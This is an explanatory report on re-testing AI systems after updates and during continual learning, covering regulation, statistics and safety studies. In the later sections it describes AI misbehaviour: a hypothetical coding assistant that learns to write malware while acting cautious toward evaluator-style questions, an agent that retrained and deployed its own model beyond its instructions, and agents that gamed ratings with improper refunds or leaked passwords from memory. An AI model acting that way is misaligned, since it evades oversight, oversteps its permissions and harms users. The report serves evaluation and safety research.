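A model trained on an earlier model's output can easily lose rare material. If the earlier model uses some correct but unusual phrase in one reply out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 replies has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. A successor trained only on a sample without the phrase may never produce it, and the same is true of any model trained on the successor's output. A test set drawn from the same sample would not reveal the loss, because it would not contain the phrase either.

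*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) counters that collapse depends on discarding the original data. In its experiments, models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the real data instead of replacing it.

Suppose, for example, that the model is just the average of n measurements, and its squared error after training on real data is v. Each generation produces n new measurements scattered around the latest average. If every generation trains only on the newest batch, each adds another v, so the error after 20 rounds is 20v. If each trains on all batches so far, the kth round adds only v/k², because the new batch is one of k, and the total error never exceeds about 1.64v.

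Keeping the original data therefore prevents most of the damage, at least in this case. Generated data is still worse than real data, since 20 batches of real measurements would have cut the error to v/20. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even with mixed data, and suggests that developers may need fresh real data in every round. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse, because error that stays within a limit can still be a lasting loss compared with training on real data. A model also can't learn from old data about anything that has happened since.

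Updates from user feedback fall somewhere between these cases. The model writes the replies, but users choose which ones to reward, and their choices add new information. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves the effect of such human filtering to later work.

### Evidence the model has not shaped

The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a group of cases that people handle without the model. The hospital could choose some patients at random and withhold their warnings from staff, while still recording the model's predictions. The table shows the drawbacks of doing this in the worked example, and how precisely the hospital could estimate the untreated risk of patients with the sign.

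| Share of patients held out | Held-out patients with the sign | Extra deteriorations | Approximate 95% range for the untreated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 7 | 19–61% |
| 5% | 50 | 18 | 26–54% |
| 10% | 100 | 36 | 30–50% |

Even the smallest group would be enough to show that the candidate's figure of 4 percent is badly wrong. The comparison also shows whether patients do better with the model, which is the purpose of validation. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Ibrahim Habli of the University of York likewise warned against judging a medical AI only by its accuracy.

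But those seven patients would deteriorate because staff didn't get a warning that the hospital already had. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss this in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* under the principles of doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice, along with consent and honesty towards patients. They also consider equipoise, which is uncertainty about which treatment is better. Before anyone knows whether a model helps, a hold-out set resembles an ordinary clinical trial. Once a trial has shown a large benefit, uncertainty no longer justifies withholding warnings, although the hospital still needs new evidence for each update. Withholding warnings only from patients near the threshold would do less harm, but it would teach the hospital little about those at highest risk.

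The objection is weak for many other products. The refund company could send 2 percent of its chats straight to staff, which those customers might prefer. It could then compare their callback rate with that of the other customers.

Some outcomes are beyond the model's influence. Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment can't change a diagnosis that was already true when staff collected the data, so models that detect an existing condition avoid the reversed labels. A hospital could test its model against a scan taken before anyone saw the score. This keeps the score from affecting the test result, but what matters is often the patient's future, which the scan may not show.

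An independent measurement isn't enough to validate a model if treatment can change the outcome being measured. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* describes a patient in whom staff confirmed delirium with a separate bedside assessment that the model didn't use as an input. This keeps the model's score from becoming the diagnosis. But if a warning had led staff to prevent the delirium, the assessment would have correctly found none, and the warning would have looked like a false alarm.

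Waiting for later outcomes, such as whether a customer calls back within a week, can expose false reassurance that users would rate highly at the time. But waiting doesn't remove the effect of treatment on the outcome, since a patient saved today is usually still alive next month. It is also too slow for a model that changes every few hours.

Expert reviewers can judge what would probably have happened without the model. Doctors could read each patient's record up to the warning, without seeing the score or the outcome, and estimate the risk. Their estimates are opinions about something nobody observed, and doctors who have worked with the model for years may have come to estimate risk the way it does. Reviewing a random sample is expensive, but reviewing only the warnings would leave out the patients the model missed.

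### Recording when people followed the model

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model's predictions. Without such records, evaluators can't rule out that a warning changed the care of any patient who had one. In Eskenazi's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking these patients promptly, and his co-author Girish Nadkarni adds that the findings are a reason to maintain predictive models regularly, not to distrust them.

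Developers can't tell from the records how to handle the affected patients. Removing them from the training data leaves fewer examples of serious illness. In Vaid's simulations, adding a note to records when staff had acted on a prediction made the models rely too heavily on the note and do worse on new patients. In the main retraining simulation, neither method restored the lost specificity.

Adam and colleagues had more success by dropping every case that the model had predicted would end in death. This worked almost as well as dropping only the false labels, which no real hospital could identify. But they kept the original records, so their model still had examples of patients like those dropped. If the hospital in the worked example dropped all its warned patients and trained on that year alone, it would have no patients with the sign to learn from.

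Comparing warnings that staff followed with those they ignored can mislead, because doctors tend to ignore warnings about patients who look well. Suppose staff treat 600 of the 1,000 patients with the sign and leave 400 untreated. If they chose at random, 160 of the 400 would deteriorate, matching the true untreated risk of 40 percent. If they instead left patients who looked well untreated and only 80 deteriorated, the hospital would underestimate the risk as 20 percent and might stop issuing warnings. It should therefore record why staff ignored each warning.

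Fresh test data can also come from somewhere the model isn't in use. The German researchers ran models from other hospitals on one hospital's live cases without installing them there, so those models couldn't have influenced the results. A local model might have influenced them, and patients at another hospital may differ in ways that matter. For a chatbot, a developer can pay people to write questions and answers without the chatbot's help, but has to check that they don't use it. Like any fixed test set, the new questions become less useful with reuse, so the developer has to keep paying for more.

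## When re-testing is required: every update, large updates, or changes approved in advance

An operator who needs fresh test questions, expert reviews and hold-out groups for every update has to pay for them repeatedly. The rule from NSA and its partners requires testing "each time", but it doesn't specify how much is enough. An operator could run its full test suite after every change, match the tests to the risk of the change, or seek a new assessment only when a change crosses a set threshold.

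"Each time" is best read as every update, since operators train on votes in batches, though it could literally mean every vote. On this reading, a company that retrains every quarter has to test four times a year, while Cursor's fastest schedule would require about 1,750 tests a year.

Elsewhere in the same document, the agencies write that how often to check a model's data depends on the system and its use, and they recommend continuous monitoring in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. That passage concerns data drift rather than updates, but it shows that they accept that higher risk calls for more checking.

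### The full suite after every change

The best argument for running every test after every update is that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which updates will be harmful. Neither the number of training examples nor their subject predicts this well. A fixed rule also protects testers from pressure, because if only "major" updates need the full suite, a team with a deadline has a reason to call its update minor.

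The cost of re-testing every update depends on how often the operator updates the model. Suppose a full suite with paid reviewers costs $20,000 and takes five days. Testing quarterly updates would cost $80,000 a year. Testing updates every five hours would cost about $35 million a year, and 24 more candidates would be waiting by the time the first results came back. Each run also makes the hidden test questions slightly less useful, so the operator would have to replace them more often.

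Delaying a repair to test it can do harm. If a flaw in the current model exposes 100 private conversations a day, it will expose 500 more during a five-day test of the repaired model and 50 during a half-day test. Like any update, the repair may break something else, so releasing it untested would be reckless. A reasonable compromise is to test the repair and check for the most dangerous kinds of failure, release the model, and then run the rest of the suite immediately. This departs from the agencies' rule, which puts testing before release, so the operator should decide in advance which emergencies justify it.

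Some recent evidence suggests that full re-testing may be wasteful. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that control which part of a screenshot a model enlarges before it clicks. A program that helps one model can hinder another, so its owner has to decide whether to keep it after switching models. Running the whole program on the new model takes two to four requests per task. A shorter test, called replay, takes one, because the new model reuses the enlarged views that the old model chose.

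Zhang and colleagues tried this with two switches between Anthropic models, on two sets of tasks. Replay led to decisions at least as good as those from policies that also used a limited number of full runs. Keeping the old decisions matched the best possible choice in three of the four settings. However, no program detectably changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse, so the experiment did not include the situation re-testing is meant to catch, as they acknowledge.

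Operators can easily make the same mistake with their own records. If one update in 50 does serious harm, a company has a 67 percent chance of getting through 20 updates without a seriously harmful one, and its full test suite will then look like a waste of money.

### Tests matched to the risk

The risk of an update depends on the harm a failure would do and how much the update has changed the model's behaviour. An operator can judge the harm in advance, since a wrong diagnosis matters more than a poor film recommendation, but it has to compare the updated model with the current one to know how much the behaviour has changed.

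The operator can therefore use a cheap comparison, such as the leakage test, to decide which updates need the full suite. Suppose the comparison costs $500 per update, the full suite costs $20,000, and one update in ten needs the full suite. The average cost is then $2,500 per update, an eighth of the cost of running the suite on every update.

The risk of this saving is that the comparison misses a planted trigger phrase because none of the sampled requests contains it. A few tests, such as those for privacy leaks and dangerous requests, should therefore run on every candidate, and the full suite should run at fixed intervals even if no update has set off an alarm.

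The need for re-testing depends on the kind of change as well as its size. An operator that monitors only its own training runs would miss a new model version from its provider, an edited prompt template or an updated document collection. Zhou adds that in regulated fields, a large enough shift in behaviour may call for a new assessment or a report to the regulator.

### A new assessment only above a threshold

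Thresholds make the most sense when someone outside the company has to do the assessment. No regulator could review 1,750 updates a year for one product. If every improvement needed fresh approval, manufacturers would make fewer of them, and patients would be left with older models.

The weakness of re-testing only after large updates is that small changes can add up. If a recruitment model needs a new assessment only when an update changes more than 5 percent of its shortlisting decisions, ten updates that each change 1 percent will never trigger one. A company could also avoid an assessment by splitting one big update into several small ones. Comparing each updated model with the last fully assessed version solves both problems.

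A company still has to test updates that fall below the threshold for outside assessment. It can run a short set of tests on every update, run the full suite when the risk calls for it, and return to the regulator only when a change exceeds what the regulator has accepted. Most of the formal rules fit somewhere in this arrangement, although they differ in what they leave to the company.

### The European Union's AI Act

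The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or form part of a medical device. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their life. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and deal with any feedback loops that remain. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

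Article 15(4) sets no timetable for tests. Its wording clearly covers the feedback loop in predictive policing software that sends patrols back to the same streets. It fits the hospital example less well, because the warnings that spoiled the records there were accurate, not biased.

A conformity assessment is the check, required before sale, that a system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the definition in Article 3(23). A change is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

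*Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to the system. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so there may be no outside check. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body, and products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

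Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, which says that companies reassessing a modified product don't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification hasn't affected. This works for a machine that gets a new motor and keeps its brakes, but it is risky for a neural network, where training on one subject can change answers on another. A provider should therefore have to show by measurement that an aspect is unaffected before skipping its tests.

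Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning are also not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Planned quarterly retraining seems to be covered too. A model that engineers deliberately retrain doesn't obviously fit that description, but Article 3(23) already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment from its definition of a substantial modification.

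This gives providers a reason to describe their future changes as broadly as they can. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who has to re-assess what later. Changes still have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. That fixed starting point should help against the slow accumulation of changes, although the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't explain how to add up several changes.

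Several ordinary cases remain unclear. A retailer might retrain its recruitment model on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift the results for different demographic groups. Or its vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version and change the system's accuracy. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count. Schnurr suggests including lists of changes that do and don't count, as European guidance on medical devices already does.

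Separate assessments can also miss harm caused by the way systems interact. In one of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses a model to rate patients' risk before surgery, and a second company's model uses that rating to set how readily an alarm sounds on the ward. The first company recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance. Suppose this moves 200 of 1,000 patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk one. The ward model will wait longer before raising an alarm for those 200, though nobody has changed it. The update may make the risk model more accurate and stay within the plan, but still make the ward less safe.

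These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but a conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the high-risk requirements, so there is little to assess until they apply.

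Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. A company with an old recruitment model therefore has a reason not to update it, even when an update would make it fairer.

### Change plans at the FDA

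The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get updates approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides such a plan into a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned modifications without a new submission for each one.

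The protocol does most of the work. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, lists its four elements:

- **Data management** covers how the manufacturer collects new data, establishes the correct answers, and keeps training and test data apart.
- **Re-training** covers which parts of the model may change and what prompts a new round of training.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the tests, the statistical methods and the pass marks.
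- **Update procedures** cover how the new version reaches users and what the manufacturer tells them about it.

Under such a plan, the manufacturer tests every modification, but FDA doesn't review every result. The plan therefore meets the agencies' "each time" standard for testing, while a threshold still determines which changes need a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for making that decision.

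### A radiology model retrained every quarter

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the model every quarter on new adult X-rays from the same types of machine. The company tests each retrained version on 500 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and were never used for training. The new version passes if the test rules out a fall in the detection rate of more than three percentage points from the version FDA originally authorised.

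The calculation is the non-inferiority test used for verification. If the candidate gains 15 detections and loses 10, the change is 5/500, or 1 point, and the standard error is √25/500, also 1 point. The lower limit is 1 − 1.64 × 1, or −0.6 points, which is well above −3.

| Quarter | Change | Gains and losses | Lower limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Retrained on new adult X-rays | 15 and 10 | −0.6 points | Released under the plan |
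| Second | Retrained again | 12 and 20 | −3.5 points | Not released |
| Third | Retrained after correcting faulty labels | 22 and 14 | −0.4 points | Released under the plan |
| Fourth | Trained to read children's X-rays too | 25 and 9 | +1.3 points | Needs a new submission |

The fourth candidate has the best score but is outside the plan, because the plan covers only adults. Its test on adult X-rays does not measure how well it reads children's X-rays.

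The second candidate's detection rate for collapsed lungs was 1.6 points lower, which is within the tolerance, but 500 X-rays were too few to rule out a larger fall. With 1,000 X-rays and the same rates of gain and loss, the lower limit would have been −2.9 points and the candidate would have passed. The plan therefore has to set the number of X-rays in advance, or the company could keep adding more until the candidate passed.

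If candidates are compared only with the authorised version, a later one could lose all the improvement made in the first quarter and still pass. The plan should therefore also require a comparison with the current version. It should set separate pass marks for false alarms and require results for important groups, such as patients X-rayed in bed. The new X-rays come from hospitals where radiologists have already seen the model's flags, so the people labelling these X-rays for the test should not see them.

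FDA accepted a plan of this kind as early as February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit legal authority over such plans. These facts show that manufacturers and the regulator find the plans workable, but it would take results from hospitals after successive updates to show whether devices updated under a plan do better or worse than devices whose makers submit each change.

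### Security codes and frontier models

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, tells developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and to test and evaluate its security again. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which was developed from the code, contains the same requirement. The standard's provision doesn't define "major", so the developer has to decide which updates qualify. The required tests concern security, so a customer-service model could pass them and still give unhelpful answers about refunds.

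The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped develop the code and co-wrote the guidance that says "each time". The code and the guidance are compatible if every update needs some testing and a major one needs a complete new security evaluation.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a chapter for the most capable models. A company that signs it must revise its risk report when it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change in the EU. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

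Laboratories have set their own triggers, which they revise often. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model assessed. The policy set this threshold at a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better training methods. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment, which is one way to catch many small changes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models and smaller updates that proved unexpectedly capable.

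These policies were written for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they base re-testing on changes in a model's capabilities. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update probably wouldn't have required re-testing under either policy. But OpenAI has since published safety results for routine ChatGPT updates, so a company can test well beyond what its policy requires.

| Rule | Trigger | Required tests | Who decides whether it applies |
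|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, 2025 | Any new data or feedback in the model | Verification and validation, with no set depth | The operator |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | New conformity assessment | The provider, subject to the authorities |
| FDA change plan | Each modification in the plan | The tests and pass marks in the protocol | The manufacturer, under a plan FDA has approved |
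| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | A major update | New security testing and evaluation | The developer |
| EU code for general-purpose models | A material change, or six months for top models | New risk assessment after a material change | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Comprehensive capability assessment | Anthropic |
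| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A new frontier model, or an unexpectedly capable update | Tests for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI |

Only the FDA plan has an outsider agree to the pass marks before the update exists. Under the other rules, the company that wants to release the update usually decides whether it requires re-testing, and often grades the test too.

### When nobody announces the update

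These triggers work only if the people responsible for testing know about the change. A company that builds on a model hosted on a provider's computers may not know. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) explain in *Test Before You Deploy* that a provider can change the weights, safety policies or servers without changing the product's name.

They cite a fault at Anthropic in August 2025, when routing errors affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. Nobody had put new data into the model, so the agencies' rule wouldn't have required a test. They also cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from formatting marks the later version added around its code. A programmer could delete the marks in seconds, but an automated system built to run plain code would have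 stopped working.

Only the customer knows that its billing program depends on a particular format, so the customer has to test that and needs information from the provider to do so. Under the European Union's amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The article doesn't specifically mention notice of updates, so the company building the high-risk system should ask for the agreement to include it. The UK code goes further by recommending that developers offer customers previews of new models and access to fixed versions.

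Chishti and colleagues propose that customers set up their own pass-or-fail checks. The customer writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for the model. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would do, runs each prompt several times, and compares each group's results with that group's pass mark. In their example, an assistant that writes code for servers must produce database code that passes its tests more than 95 percent of the time, format all structured data correctly, and commit no security violations. A failure in any group leads to a review, after which the customer might rewrite its prompts or switch to a backup.

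They tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable from model to model, but structured data varied. One model wrapped its output in extra material, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. An average score could have hidden these failures. But most of the comparisons were between openly different models, so they show what a gate can catch when a customer switches models and don't measure how often providers make silent changes.

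One result did suggest a silent change, though chance could also explain it. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. A model that fails a test one time in ten will pass three runs in a row 73 percent of the time and fail at least once in the next three 27 percent of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their pass marks by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough.

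A customer who gets no notice of updates has to test on a regular schedule. Suppose the customer sends the model 200 questions a day, drawn at random from a large bank, and the model normally fails 2 percent of them. An alarm that sounds at ten or more failures in a day would go off by chance about three times a year. If a silent update raised the failure rate to 6 percent, the alarm would have a 77 percent chance of sounding on the first day and about a 95 percent chance by the second. The alarm would take much longer to detect a small change, or one confined to a few questions.

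By then customers would already have been using the changed model for a day or two. A gate can keep an update out only if the provider lets the customer stay on the old version while the customer tests the new one. If the provider replaces the model in place, the customer can use the same tests only to detect that something has changed, and it needs another model ready to switch to.

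## Systems that go on learning while in use

A customer who tests a hosted model on a schedule relies on it staying the same between updates. With continual learning, which is learning that goes on during use, a system may change after every conversation. If it learns separately from each user, each user soon has a different system. The agencies' rule requires testing each time new data goes into a model, but a system that learns continually takes in data constantly, so there is never a finished version to test.

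### How an evaluation expires

An evaluation is out of date once the system in use has changed so much since testing that the results no longer describe it. A system that learns in use reaches this point gradually and without notice, whereas a frozen model reaches it at the next update, on a date the developer knows.

Suppose a test finds that an assistant refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, and its operator can accept a fall of one percentage point. If each session lowers the rate by 0.001 points, the test result is out of date after 1,000 sessions. An assistant that learns from all its users, with 10,000 sessions a day, reaches that limit in under two and a half hours. A personal copy that learns only from its owner's five sessions a day takes 200 days.

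The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, describes how a model's refusals could weaken without a deliberate attack. In its example, an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, CodeBot adjusts its weights whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some object to a refusal, saying that they work in security and need the code to test a client's defences. Many are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns that people who object are usually satisfied when it gives in, so it refuses less often.

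More feedback of this kind wouldn't correct the error. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people who object are honest and 50 are criminals. All of them would be disappointed by a refusal and pleased by working code, so their reactions don't help CodeBot tell the two groups apart. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and be more cautious with those. Repeating the original test would then give reassuring results even though CodeBot was writing malware for ordinary users.

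CodeBot is a thought experiment, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a similar decline in real models. They trained two small models for 200 steps on coding problems the models had written themselves, and every ten steps tested their responses to harmful requests. Safety fell gradually, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In a related model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the starting level. No users took part, so the experiment supports the general worry about forgetting more than the specific scenario about objections.

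### What has reached products

General-purpose models that update their weights while in use are still mostly a forecast. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that, as of December 2025, no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, likewise describes the weights of deployed frontier models as frozen. Published accounts up to early December 2026 don't show that this has changed. Cursor's models come closest, but they are separate versions released in quick succession.

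Learning through stored notes is much further along than learning through routine weight updates. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that already save useful memories and revise their own instructions, with a person approving the changes. It calls routine weight updates a harder step, because companies first need good ways to handle forgetting, poisoning, testing and rollback.

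Narrow systems are easier to update while in use because each has one well-defined task. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that the software company MVTec added continual learning to its industrial vision software in June 2026. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with other methods, though the study doesn't establish that Bosch's factories use it.

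Google has published two designs that could let language models learn by changing their weights during use. Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. The model built to test it had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Forecasts of when continual learning will be solved differ. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, while Raschka expected in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that continual learning would be a theme of 2027. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as learning. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini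 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, but a model could do this by carrying notes from one game to the next, without changing its weights.

A model's weights could also change in use without anyone at the company planning it. In September 2026 the security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, an experiment in which one open model powered both a coding agent and an application. The researchers told the agent that the application was giving users wrong answers and asked it to fix this. The agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a model. It retrained the shared model without being told to and deployed the new version, which future copies of the agent would also use. Irregular also showed that such retraining could remove a refusal the model had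 learned. A company can prevent this by requiring separate permission to train a model and to deploy it.

### The case for evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study the whole course of a learning system's behaviour, which they call its trajectory. They say that in a release test, the developer tests one version and assumes the results will hold for every user and at every later date.

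Learning in use makes both assumptions false. The system's output depends on the input, x, and on an internal state, z, which includes the conversation so far, any stored memories and the weights. A frozen system starts each question with the same z, so a test of x today also applies tomorrow. In a learning system, z depends on everything that particular copy has processed, so two people who ask the same question can get answers from copies with very different internal states.

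Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the ideal of testing after every change infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns often and separately for each user. A $10 test after each of a million daily sessions would cost $10 million a day. They conclude that evaluators should instead map the behaviours a system could develop, estimate how likely each is, and forecast how individual copies will change.

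The argument for forecasting is weakest where it assumes that an operator who can't test every copy must forecast instead, since the operator could test a random sample. But even if 300 randomly chosen copies all passed, nearly 1 percent of all copies could still be faulty. With a million users, that is almost 10,000 copies, and the operator wouldn't know which ones. The result also starts to go out of date immediately as the copies keep learning, and testing personal copies may expose what users told them. Sampling and forecasting therefore work best together.

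### Sandboxes and monitors

To map what a system can become, evaluators would build a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a test environment in which many copies of the system go through long series of simulated sessions. The evaluators can write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system's replies, or let the system choose its next task. After each session, the copy receives feedback and learns from it as it would in real use. Periodically, the evaluators switch learning off while they run ordinary tests of ability and safety, so that the copy doesn't learn how to pass them.

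Each simulated history yields examples of a copy's state, the inputs that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. Evaluators can use these to train a predictive monitor, a second model that forecasts how a deployed copy will behave after further use. Its probabilities should be calibrated, so that if it assigns each of 200 copies a 10 percent chance of losing its refusals within a month, about 20 do. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a working example that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts within a single conversation, which is far easier than forecasting months of use.

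Simulated histories may also be too simple. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that evaluators can fill a memory with as much text as a real one, but can't easily reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months. In a real office, an assistant's advice in March might cause a complaint in May, which might lead the user to correct the assistant in June.

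### Limits of forecasting

Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two obstacles from the mathematics of changing systems. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the difference between a copy's forecast and actual behaviour doubles every k sessions. Starting from an error of d, the forecast remains within a tolerance T for about

k × log₂(T/d)

sessions. With k equal to 10, a starting error of 0.1 points and a tolerance of 10 points, the forecast lasts about 66 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately extends it only to about 100.

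The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and seldom leaves. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. If one history in 2,000 leads to a harmful pattern, a sandbox test with 500 simulated histories has a 78 percent chance of missing it. If a million users each had a copy of the system, about 500 copies would end up in that pattern. An attacker could also search for histories that lead there. Sandbox tests can reveal a harmful pattern, but they can't prove that a system has none.

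An experiment by Shao and colleagues shows how suddenly an agent's behaviour can change, although nobody has shown that commercial systems behave chaotically. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its past cases, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. At round 50, a monitor could have predicted the collapse only by foreseeing that customer's request and rating. The experiment shows that such a collapse can happen, but it used too few test requests to estimate how often.

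Developers could choose learning methods whose effects are easier to predict. Under a contractive update rule, two copies that receive the same inputs become more alike. If each session shrinks the difference between them by 10 percent, only about 0.5 percent of it remains after 50 sessions. But what one user taught the system would fade at the same rate, so making the system more predictable would also make its learning less useful. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change.

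Critics might object that chaos and multiple attractors are unavoidable in any general-purpose learner. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is possible but say only experiments can settle it. They also argue that output filters may not be enough, because filters can stop plainly harmful text but may miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late. This argument is convincing for CodeBot, whose malware might look like any other code.

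Another objection is that developers already explore possible behaviours by attacking and retraining models before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but those tests don't use information about what happens to a particular copy after release. They also reject the older practice of running a full test after each learning step, because it suits a system with only a few defined tasks. That practice would still suit the factory software. Their proposal is a research plan, and its value for general-purpose systems depends on monitors that nobody has yet shown to work over long periods.

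### Stored memory

Products with stored memory already have part of this problem, even though their weights stay the same. A release test with an empty memory doesn't show how the system will behave after it has stored six months of notes. But people can read notes written in ordinary language, and an operator can delete a harmful one, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from a model's weights.

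Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems three times and save the strategies it had learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. When given the saved strategies, the same model refused 54.4 percent. Telling it to treat memories as references and make its own decisions raised the rate only to 66.9 percent.

Comparing an assistant's failures in January and June doesn't show whether memory caused the change, because the requests may have changed too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with 1,867 emails from the period before the energy company Enron collapsed. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated both with and without memory as the mail became more frequent and more sensitive.

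In one study, researchers kept the requests fixed and varied only the assistant's memory. They built up the memory from harmless office work, saved a copy after every 200 interactions, and gave the assistant the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting it store them. They counted a violation only if the assistant behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In two simulated offices, the violation rate reached roughly 30 to 50 percent for designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed between about 10 and 20 percent for a design that used mainly recent items.

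No attacker was involved. One assistant had read that employee A would receive £15,000 in severance pay and employee B £25,000. It summarised these amounts as a range, and when employee C asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. The researchers chose requests because they had caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates don't show how often this happens in real offices. Randomly chosen requests produced lower rates but the same upward trend.

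The team found a similar trend in agents that keep notes as plain files and run commands on a user's computer. On 20 programming tasks, the agents exposed planted passwords more often as unrelated, harmless notes accumulated, up to 20,000 tokens (fragments of text). This happened in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the danger.

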